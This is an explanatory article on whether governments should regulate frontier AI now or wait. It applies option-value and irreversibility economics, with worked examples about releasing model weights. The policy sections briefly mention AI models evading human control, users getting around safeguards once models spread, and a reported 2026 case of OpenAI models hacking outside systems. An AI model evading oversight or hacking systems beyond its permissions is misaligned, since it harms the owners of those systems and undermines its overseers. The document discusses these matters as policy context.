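# Regulating Frontier AI Now or Learning First: Option Value and Irreversibility

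## What is the choice between regulating AI now and learning first?

Governments have argued since about 2023 over when to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nobody knows how dangerous or useful the next models will be. A rule written too early may hold back a valuable technology or target the wrong harm, and may be slow to repeal, but if lawmakers wait, millions of people may already have the technology. Some economists and policy writers conclude that governments should learn more before they act. Others use much of the same reasoning to argue that governments should act while control is still possible. Both groups draw on a branch of economics about decisions that are hard to undo, which researchers first developed for questions such as whether to dam a valley or build a factory.

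### Frontier AI and the kinds of rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training, in which software processes huge amounts of text, code and images and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that material well. Training also produces skills such as programming, and the developer often finds out what a model can do only by trying it.

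In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model more narrowly, as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" matters because many of the safeguards they propose have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. When they wrote, they saw no sign that any model in use had reached that level.

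Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers favour it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's danger. New York's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A chip that performs 10^15 calculations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute as a first way to pick out the models that matter, but such thresholds are rough filters because, as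 they warned, better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

How much control a developer keeps over a model after training depends on how it releases the model. Many frontier models stay on the developer's servers, and users reach them through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and run the trained parameters. Researchers and small firms benefit a good deal from this because they can study and adapt the model on their own machines, but the developer can no longer monitor the model or take it back.

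Rules for frontier AI differ mainly in how much they prevent a developer from doing. Disclosure rules prevent very little, since they only require the developer to publish how it manages risk and to tell a regulator about serious incidents. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers disclosure the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Testing rules require the developer to check a model for dangerous capabilities, sometimes with an outside auditor, but the developer can often release the model whatever the tests find.

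Licensing gives that decision to a government, which must grant permission before a company deploys a model, or even before it trains one. Limits on development go further and include caps on training compute and outright pauses. Some proposals fall between these types. For example, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give the federal government this power.

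### The rules in December 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the binding American rules written for frontier AI come from three states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws rely on disclosure and that Illinois also requires independent audits. The federal government relies on a voluntary pact, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"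 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation. The six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterm elections could lead to a federal standard.

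The European Union has the broadest binding law. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and to most other matters since August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, but this does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that formal standards would. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. China's binding rules focus on services open to the public. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures on generative AI have required providers whose services can shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register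 their algorithms with the state. Further rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A national standards committee also publishes a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the problem of when to regulate a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can easily change its course but cannot yet foresee the effects that would justify doing so. Once those effects are clear, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies have developed around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge used the car as one example. An early British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time exhaust fumes and congestion had become the main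 complaints, whole cities depended on cars.

Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions that they can easily correct, and to keep looking for signs that a correction is needed. He saw this as an alternative to either guessing early or acting late, when change is difficult. Option-value reasoning starts from a similar idea and is used to estimate how much the ability to correct a decision is worth.

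*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, restates the problem for frontier AI as an "evidence dilemma". Premature action may entrench policies that do not work, and delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried chiefly about technologies becoming entrenched, but here the rules can become entrenched too, so a government that acts early may also find its decision hard to reverse.

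AI is also moving faster than the car, which took decades to reshape cities. According to Ziosi, several risks of frontier AI went from hypothetical to documented in the year or so after California passed SB 53, including the risk of models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Lawmakers may therefore have only a short time, or none, when they know enough to act and can still do so easily.

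### When is an open choice worth something?

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly action later, after learning more. The term comes from finance. A mining company that owns an undeveloped site can dig now or wait to see how the price of copper changes, and the freedom to wait is worth money to it. A government that has not yet regulated AI holds a similar option. Arguably, a government also holds one if it can still restrict a dangerous model because no copies have left the developer's servers. Whether such an option has any value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and future learning.

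Uncertainty means that the decision-maker does not know which choice will turn out better. If they knew today, they would have no reason to keep the alternatives open. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's models hacked outside systems in 2026 and that the new law did not cover it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, calls that a mistake. The episode gives some support to each side, because lawmakers who had waited would have known which harm to write for, but a broader law might have covered it from the start.

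The second condition, irreversibility, is how hard it is to restore an earlier state, if it can be restored at all. Without irreversibility, a government could try one policy, observe the result and switch without loss, so it would gain nothing by waiting. For example, in February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies already on private computers.

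Future learning means getting better information in time to change the decision. A government that expects to know no more in five years gains nothing by waiting until then. A law can itself supply information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and Ziosi presents it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Who learns also matters. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours but, as Bot Mutiny notes, exempts them from its public records law, so officials will learn things from them that voters and outside researchers may not.

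All three conditions have to hold, and people who disagree about AI policy often disagree about just one of them. For example, someone who thinks AI companies can patch most harms after the fact doubts that AI's spread is irreversible, while someone who expects decisive evidence only from a disaster doubts that we will learn in time.

### Irreversibility by degrees

Few actions are completely reversible or completely irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. An open-weight release is much harder to reverse because nobody can recall the copies, though an old model may matter less once defences improve and newer models overtake it. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the harm would be close to permanent.

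Rules also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A legislature can repeal a duty to publish safety plans by a simple vote, and the companies lose only what they have spent on lawyers and paperwork. A licensing system is harder to remove once the agency, its staff and licensed firms all have reasons to keep it. The EU partly reversed its law by postponing the high-risk rules about two years after the law's publication. Legislators can also make a rule easier to replace. The three state laws allow developers to meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognises one, and Morrison Foerster observes that this would not require amending the state laws.

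The comparison should include how long each outcome would take to reverse, as well as the cost. If a country needs five years to rebuild an AI industry that a bad rule drove abroad, or five years to secure its power grid against a model that has already spread, the harm during those years is real even though the country eventually recovers. Showing that AI's spread or its regulation is irreversible is therefore of little use. Anyone arguing for waiting or for acting has to say how much each would cost to undo and how long that would take.

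### Three positions

People who want to wait for evidence treat unused regulatory power as an asset. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies the idea of a real option to AI bills and argues that regulators who hold back can respond better once they see where the problems are.

People who want to act before capabilities spread worry more about losing control of the models. Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models may proliferate quickly and that users could then get around the safeguards, so governments need safety standards, and the means to enforce them, early.

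Others would build the capacity to regulate without yet restricting development. Bullock (2026) wants governments to hire experts and collect information from AI companies now, and to save heavier rules for the more powerful systems that may come. Bullock developed this approach, called "radical optionality", with Christoph Winter.

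## How is the value of waiting for information calculated?

Two 1974 papers on land use gave economists the standard method for calculating the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop a natural area without yet knowing what it would be worth untouched. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined whether to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and picked the plan with the highest total. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later counted himself among the generations of analysts who had done this. The 1974 papers showed that this practice leads to too many irreversible decisions, because planners can use what they learn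 later to preserve land only if it is still undeveloped. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, meaning that expected learning tends to make less irreversible action optimal today.

### The land problem

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) use Hanemann's notation to describe a planner who has one tract of wild land and two periods, now and later. Let d₁ = 1 if the planner develops the land now and d₁ = 0 if they preserve it, and define d₂ the same way for the second period. Development is permanent, so a planner who develops now has no choice later. The planner knows the first-period benefits, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefits, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), also depend on θ (theta), which represents what the planner does not know today, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a useful drug.

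If the planner develops now, the expected total is

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

where E means the average over all the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely each one is. News about θ cannot change this total because the planner can no longer act on it.

If the planner preserves the land now, the total depends on whether they will learn θ before the second period. A planner who will learn nothing has to choose the use that looks better on average:

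V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

A planner who will learn θ in time can choose the better use in each case:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Quasi-option value is V̂(0) minus V∗(0). The first-period benefits cancel, which leaves

quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The value of waiting for information is the expected gain from being able to act on later information, given that the planner takes no irreversible step now. It equals the average outcome when the planner can choose the best option after learning more, minus the average outcome of the single option that looks best without that information.

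This difference cannot be negative. An informed planner can always ignore the news and choose as an uninformed planner would, so they do at least as well, and they do better whenever the news gives them a good reason to change course. The result follows from Jensen's inequality. The average value of a convex function, such as the larger of two numbers, is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. The quasi-option value is zero when no possible news would change the decision.

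In this model, waiting has value even if the planner is not averse to risk and simply maximises the average outcome, as a large insurer might. Environmental economists already used "option value" for a different concept, which depended on people's aversion to risk and could be positive or negative, so Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value". A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss quasi-option value as timidity, but can still dispute the probabilities and payoffs used to calculate it.

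Fisher and Hanemann illustrated the size of the effect with a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike farmed corn, the plant grows back each year without replanting, so breeders hoped to use it to produce a cheaper crop. Using partly invented numbers, Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the habitat had a 25% chance of paying off, with a best case of $6.82 billion, and that development had a 90% chance, with a best case of $7 billion. The future benefits averaged $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation, but the option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop now only if the immediate gain exceeds $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored learning would develop for any immediate gain.

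The corn example also depends on the strong assumption that information arrives whether or not the planner develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought this reasonable for wild species, since scientists discover a plant's uses by studying it and not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is much less safe for a technology that people understand mainly by using it. The model also treats development as all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. The prospect of learning then does not always favour caution.

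### Releasing a capability

The same method applies to releasing an AI capability irreversibly, for instance by publishing a model's weights. Suppose that release brings society a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it brings a further benefit of 40 if the capability turns out to be mostly useful (probability 0.7) or a loss of 60 if it turns out to be mostly harmful (probability 0.3). Holding the capability back brings nothing in either period, but leaves the developer free to release it in the second. The example uses arbitrary units and does not discount the future.

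| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 | 20 |
| Hold, learn nothing, release later | 0 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 | 10 |
| Hold, learn, release later only if useful | 0 | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28 | 28 |

A developer who expects to learn nothing should release at once, because releasing is worth 20 and holding is worth only 10. If the developer expects to find out in time whether the capability is harmful, holding is worth 28, so they should hold instead. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of holding, 28 − 10 = 18, and it comes entirely from avoiding a 30% chance of losing 60.

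Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes a second use for such a number, as a "shadow tax" on the irreversible choice. An analyst who ignores learning will still make the right decision if they first subtract 18 from the value of release. Releasing now is then worth 2, less than the 10 from holding. This means the developer should release today only if the immediate benefit is more than 18, and here it is 10.

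The decision depends heavily on how likely the good outcome is. With the same payoffs, a developer who will learn nothing should release whenever the chance of a useful capability is above 50%. A developer who will learn should wait for the answer unless that chance is above about 83%. Between those two figures, the prospect of learning changes the decision from releasing to waiting. The quasi-option value peaks at 24, when the chance is 60%, and shrinks towards zero as the developer becomes sure that the capability is safe or that it is dangerous.

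So far the developer has been certain to get an answer. Suppose instead that decisive evidence only might arrive by the second period, and that without it the developer releases anyway. Holding is then worth 10 plus 18 times the chance that the evidence arrives, which exceeds the 20 from immediate release only if that chance is above about 56%. Anyone who uses this reasoning to defend a delay therefore has to explain what evidence they expect and when, not just show that the question is important and the answer unknown.

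### Investment as an option

Economists who study business investment arrived at a similar idea independently. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Pindyck noted that firms can rarely recover what they spend on a new plant but can usually delay the spending while they learn about prices, costs and demand. Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which made "real options" a standard tool for valuing projects.

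One of their examples is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, it earns 200 this year and an average of 200 a year after that. Those earnings are worth 2,200 today. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of 600, so a conventional analyst would tell the firm to build.

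But suppose the firm waits a year. If the price rises, the factory will be worth 3,300, and the firm will build it, gaining 1,700. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only 1,100, and the firm won't build it. Half of 1,700, discounted by one year, is about 773. Waiting is therefore worth 173 more than building now, even though building now would be profitable. Dixit and Pindyck define the option's value as this kind of difference, the value of the best choice when the firm can wait and learn minus the value of the best choice when it must decide now or never.

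The firm's position closely resembles that of someone holding a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. The factory corresponds to the share, and the construction cost corresponds to the fixed price. When the firm builds the factory, it exercises its option and gives up the chance to wait for news. Waiting also has a cost in both cases, because the option holder receives no dividends until they buy the share, and the firm earns nothing from widgets until it builds. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework (2015)* identifies the Dixit–Pindyck value with what traders call time value, which is the option's value minus what its holder would gain by exercising it today.

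### Are the two values the same?

Environmental economists and financial economists each had a concept of option value for irreversible decisions under uncertainty, and neither concept depended on risk aversion. Fisher argued that the two were equivalent, because the right to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something, and that information is valuable only if the decision can be postponed. If he was right, environmental economists could use the large body of results on financial options.

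Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found an error in his proof. They divided the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value, which measures the gain from new information, and the pure postponement value, which measures what the decision-maker gains or loses from delay if they learn nothing. In the notation of the land problem, the pure postponement value is V∗(0) − V(1), and it can be negative.

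In the release example, holding without learning is worth 10 and releasing now is worth 20, so the pure postponement value is −10. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore

28 − 20 = 18 − 10 = 8.

Fisher's method would have given 18. He subtracted the best result without learning from the best result with learning, but he cancelled terms as if the decision-maker would hold back in both cases. Here the best choice without learning is to release, which is worth 20, while holding is worth 10. The factory example has the same structure. Building it next year regardless of the price would be worth about 545 today, so the quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or about 227 using unrounded figures. Postponement alone loses about 55, and subtracting that gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of 173.

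According to the *Finance Framework* paper, Fisher conceded in a short reply in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, thought each side had overlooked the other's case. The two values can be equal if the decision-maker would hold back even without learning. Suppose the chance of a useful capability were only 40%. Releasing it now would be worth −10, so the developer would hold it back. Holding and learning would be worth 16 and holding without learning would be worth nothing, so both option values would be 16. The two values differ when the decision-maker would otherwise go ahead. Those are also the cases where the prospect of learning can change the decision, so the difference matters most in the cases people argue about.

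Sources still define quasi-option value differently. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for governments, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice. That definition gives 8 in the release example, while Fisher and Hanemann's gives 18. Combining one source's definition with another's figure can easily more than double the apparent benefit of delay.

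The smaller figure, 8, is also the most that the developer should pay for a study that settles the question in time. Without the study they would release and get 20, and with it they would hold and get 28. The 18 is what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to hold. Fisher and Hanemann made the same distinction when they described option value as a conditional value of information.

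### The cost of delay

People who cite "option value" in favour of delay often mean the gain from information. This gain is never negative, so on its own it makes every delay look worthwhile or at worst harmless. The decision depends on how large the gain is compared with the losses from delay.

Suppose instead that releasing the capability brought 25 in the first period rather than 10. The quasi-option value would still be 18, because first-period benefits cancel out of the formula. But releasing now would be worth 35 and holding with learning would still be worth 28, so a developer who waited would lose 7. The Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero, because the developer could choose not to wait. Recommending delay because the quasi-option value is 18 would therefore be bad advice, even though the figure is correct.

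The benefit lost by waiting also grows with the length of the delay. If holding back the capability forgoes a benefit of 10 a year, and the evidence is worth 18 whenever it comes, then waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence arrives within about 22 months. A proposal to wait "until we know more" sets no deadline, so the loss can exceed the value of the evidence without anyone noticing.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, points out that they usually compare a project with never doing it. Releasing now is worth 20 more than never releasing, and an analyst who compared that 20 with only the quasi-option value of 18 might wrongly recommend release. Holding back today also leaves the developer free to release later, which is worth 10 even if the developer learns nothing. Traeger calls this the simple option value. The two option values add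 up to 28, which is more than 20, so the developer should hold.

The *Finance Framework* paper concludes that analysts should use the Dixit–Pindyck value instead of quasi-option value, because quasi-option value cannot settle a decision without a correction. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value gives the simpler rule: postpone whenever it is positive. But he finds the separate parts more useful for showing the decision-maker's trade-off, and this seems the better approach for public policy. Two people can agree that a delay would be worth 8 but disagree about how much anyone would learn and how much society would lose in the meantime. They can check each of those estimates against evidence more easily than they can check a single net figure.

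Option value is also easy to count twice. Quasi-option value measures how much better a decision-maker does by planning to use future information. The OECD guide quotes a warning from the economist A. Myrick Freeman and colleagues that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to add to the others. A comparison of releasing now (20) with holding and learning (28) already includes the value of waiting, so adding another 18 to the 28 would be a mistake.

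The value of waiting varies a good deal in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD guide describes, it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what people would pay on average, though only 158 people took part. We can't infer much about AI from either result, but they give no reason to assume that the value of waiting is negligible or decisive.

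In AI policy, the losses from waiting depend on what is postponed. If a developer holds back a model, users lose the software, research and medical advice it would have given them. A government's delay in adopting a rule allows whatever harm the rule would have prevented in the meantime. Some of these losses may be permanent, in which case both acting and waiting close off options.

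## Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing decision, and the irreversibility effect always holds for such decisions, as Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Only a planner who holds back can use later information, so the prospect of better information can turn a decision to go ahead into a decision to wait, but never the reverse.

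Many decisions about AI are matters of degree. A developer chooses how much training compute to add to its next model and how many users to give access, and a government could limit either. The proof fails for such decisions because a planner who has gone part of the way still has choices to make, so new information is useful to them too. It may even be more useful after a large first step than after a small one.

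### Paving a field and using a chemical

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave any share of a tract of farmland but can never turn the road back into fields. The best share to pave this year is the whole tract, while next year it will be either all or none, with equal probability. Each year the planner loses half the square of the gap between the actual share and the best one. A planner who will learn nothing should pave 75% now, but one who will learn the answer before next year should pave only 67%, because better information makes unpaved land more valuable.

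Now suppose society uses a possibly toxic chemical over two periods. Using an amount a brings a benefit of a − a²/2 in each period, so society would use 1 unit in each period if it knew the chemical was safe. The damage equals half the damage rate times the square of total use over both periods. The rate is either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and nobody can undo past use.

If society will learn nothing, it should use 0.33 in each period. If it will learn the damage rate before the second period, it should use 0.5 in the first, then 1 if the chemical is safe and nothing if it is toxic. The prospect of learning therefore makes the irreversible first step larger. Because society will stop if the chemical proves toxic, the last unit it uses in the first period does less damage on average, 0.5 instead of 0.67.

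### Epstein's theorem

Epstein found a condition that separates these cases. Let x₁ be the size of the first step, x₂ the later decision, z the unknown fact and ξ (xi) the planner's probabilities for z when they choose x₂. The best result they can then expect is

J(x₁, ξ) = max E[U(x₁, x₂, z)],

where U is the total payoff, E averages over z using the probabilities ξ, and the planner picks the best x₂ that the first step still allows. The theorem concerns the slope of J, meaning how much J changes when the first step gets slightly larger:

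- If ∂J/∂x₁ is concave in ξ, a planner who expects better information should take a smaller first step, or one of the same size.
- If ∂J/∂x₁ is convex in ξ, they should take a larger first step, or one of the same size.

Better information spreads out the beliefs the planner may end up with but leaves their average unchanged. By Jensen's inequality, this lowers the planner's expected gain from enlarging the first step if that gain is a concave function of those beliefs, and raises it if the function is convex.

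In the paving example, let m be the probability that full paving will prove best, and let a be the share already paved. The part of the slope that depends on m is min(0, m − a), which is concave in m. Paving a little more doesn't reduce the later payoff if the planner would want at least that much road anyway, but reduces it at a rate of a − m if they would want less. In the chemical example, let m be the expected damage rate. The part of the slope that depends on m is then −(1 + a)m/(1 + m), which is convex in m.

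If the slope is neither concave nor convex, some improvements in information would shrink the first step and others would enlarge it.

Epstein also showed that whether the prospect of learning favours caution can depend on the planner's preferences. In his savings example, a person spends or saves over three periods and expects to learn more about the return on later savings. Money they spend now is gone, which is a reason to save more while they wait for news. But better information also makes them better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. The prospect of learning raises saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers it if above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1.

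### Option value is still never negative

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that quasi-option value, the gain from being able to act on later information, is never negative. In the chemical example, learning raises society's expected total from 0.33 to 0.5, even though it also raises first-period use. Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) shows that the same holds for decisions over many periods.

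The direction of the first step depends on how the value of information changes as that step gets larger. De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, states the rule simply. If the information is worth less after a larger first step, the prospect of learning favours a smaller one. The two examples differ in exactly this respect:

| | Paving | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Best first step without learning | 0.75 | 0.33 |
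| Best first step with learning | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Value of information after a first step of 0 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Value of information after a first step of 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.188 |

The value of information is positive throughout the table, but it falls as paving increases and rises as more of the chemical is used. A positive option value is therefore not a reason to go slowly when the choice is a matter of degree.

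The guarantee against negative values also applies only to a single decision-maker. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) models strategic settings in which failure is permanent and people's beliefs can cause it, as when a rumour makes a bank fail. In these settings, more information can do harm, and hiding it can be a rational way to survive.

### Stopping and undoing

In the 1990s, many economists advising on climate policy thought the irreversibility effect called for deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, because scientists would soon know more about the damage. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem could not support that advice. They derived a separate condition under which the effect holds. In a working-paper version,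 they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts now.

The chemical example has the same structure as their model, and changing its numbers shows why the theorem does not settle the question. Suppose the damage rate is 1.5 with a probability of 99% and 51.5 with a probability of 1%. Society should use 0.20 in the first period without learning and about 0.19 with it. If society could also reverse past use, at a cost, it should use about 0.25 with learning. Irreversibility changes the direction of learning's effect here because, after the worst news, society would want to reverse some of its past use, whereas in the original example it only wanted to stop.

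### When do preferences justify early caution?

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment includes a well-known version of the precautionary principle, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when standard economics supports this principle. In their model, people consume a good that may be toxic, the damage grows with accumulated consumption, and research gradually reveals how severe the damage is.

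Their condition compares two features of the utility function v, which describes how much people value consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them save today. The prospect of better science justifies cutting consumption now only if

P ≥ 2A.

Better science has two opposing effects on how much people consume today. It lets them consume more on average in future, so they worry less and consume more now. It also makes their future consumption more variable, because they will respond to the findings, and prudent people prepare for that by cutting back now. The second effect outweighs the first only if prudence (P) is at least twice risk aversion (A). When relative risk aversion is a constant γ (gamma), A is γ divided by consumption and P is (γ + 1) divided by consumption, so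 the condition becomes γ ≤ 1.

Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". Economists commonly assume that people mind a given risk less as they get richer, but this guarantees only P ≥ A. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high historical returns on shares would take a value of around 30, far above the cut-off. Even P ≥ 2A is enough only for a particular family of utility functions, or for risks that are small or have just two possible outcomes. Gollier and colleagues proved that for any utility function outside that family, one can construct cases where the prospect of learning favours more caution and cases where it favours less.

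They also ran simulations in which people either could or could not undo past consumption. With γ at 0.5, news strong enough to move the odds from 50:50 to 70:30 cut early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could undo it, and to below 2 when they could not. With γ at 1, learning made no difference unless past consumption was irreversible. With γ at 2, learning raised early consumption in the reversible case and had a mixed effect in the irreversible one. Irreversibility pushed towards caution, but other effects could outweigh it. In a later survey, *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) concluded for this reason that the option-value case for precaution has "a weak economic basis".

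### The defence of the irreversibility effect

Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann, who helped develop quasi-option value, thought economists had given up too much of the irreversibility effect. With Urvashi Narain, they argued that it holds widely even for gradual choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), the three pointed out that conditions like P ≥ 2A are sufficient but not necessary, so caution may still be right when they fail. This is a fair correction where Epstein's slope is neither concave nor convex. It helps less where the slope is clearly convex, because his theorem then implies that the first step should be at least as large with the prospect of learning as without it.

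Narain and colleagues also reinterpreted one of Epstein's examples, in which a firm buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning can raise or lower the number of machines the firm should buy, which Epstein took as ambiguous. They measured the firm's flexibility by the range of output it could still reach. Buying fewer machines leaves a wider range if workers can easily replace machines, while buying more leaves a wider range if they cannot. In both cases, the firm that expects to learn chooses the more flexible option.

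This restores the link between learning and flexibility but drops the link between flexibility and doing less, which is the one that matters for arguments about caution. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, are sceptical even of the first link. They found that learning favours first steps that make later mistakes more damaging, because someone with better information makes fewer mistakes. They also found that the classic result depends on a strict barrier to reversal. If reversal instead gets harder the further one goes, as with most real policies, the direction of learning's effect is usually ambiguous.

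Narain and colleagues accepted that the effect fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another, which economists call a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution. This explains Epstein's savings result, because someone who wants steady consumption spends more now when their later prospects improve. In their simulations, this unwillingness, not high risk aversion, caused the failure. They considered the case unusual, since cost-benefit analysts normally add up benefits over time. But the chemical example also adds them up, and learning still favours more early use. In a later version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they added that the effect holds if information is worth more to someone in a more flexible position. This condition is close to De Lara's rule, and someone still has to show that it holds for any particular technology.

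### How fast to scale or deploy AI

Expecting researchers to know more about AI's dangers soon is not enough to settle whether companies should scale and deploy AI faster or slower in the meantime. The case for going slower also requires that bad news would make us want to undo earlier deployment. This is plausible for open-weight models, since the copies stay in circulation. It is less obvious for a model on its developer's servers if switching it off would end most of the harm.

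Anyone who argues for going faster because we can correct course later has to show that we could stop. In the original chemical example, society stops as soon as the news is bad. If people instead come to depend on the chemical, so that use cannot fall below its first-period level, the prospect of learning lowers first-period use from 0.33 to 0.27 rather than raising it to 0.5. Businesses that rebuild their work around AI could create the same kind of dependence.

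Both arguments concern only how expecting to learn changes a decision. How cautious to be overall depends mostly on how likely and how severe the harm is. Even when learning favours more use of the chemical, society still uses only half as much in the first period as it would if it knew the chemical was safe.

Like the corn example, these models assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever the planner does, which may not be true of AI.

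## What if both a rule and its absence are hard to undo?

In the land and chemical examples, the cautious choice was easy to reverse. Early AI regulation is harder to reverse because companies spend money on compliance and drop some products, and repealing the rule does not fully reverse these losses. Waiting may be just as hard to undo if capabilities spread in the meantime.

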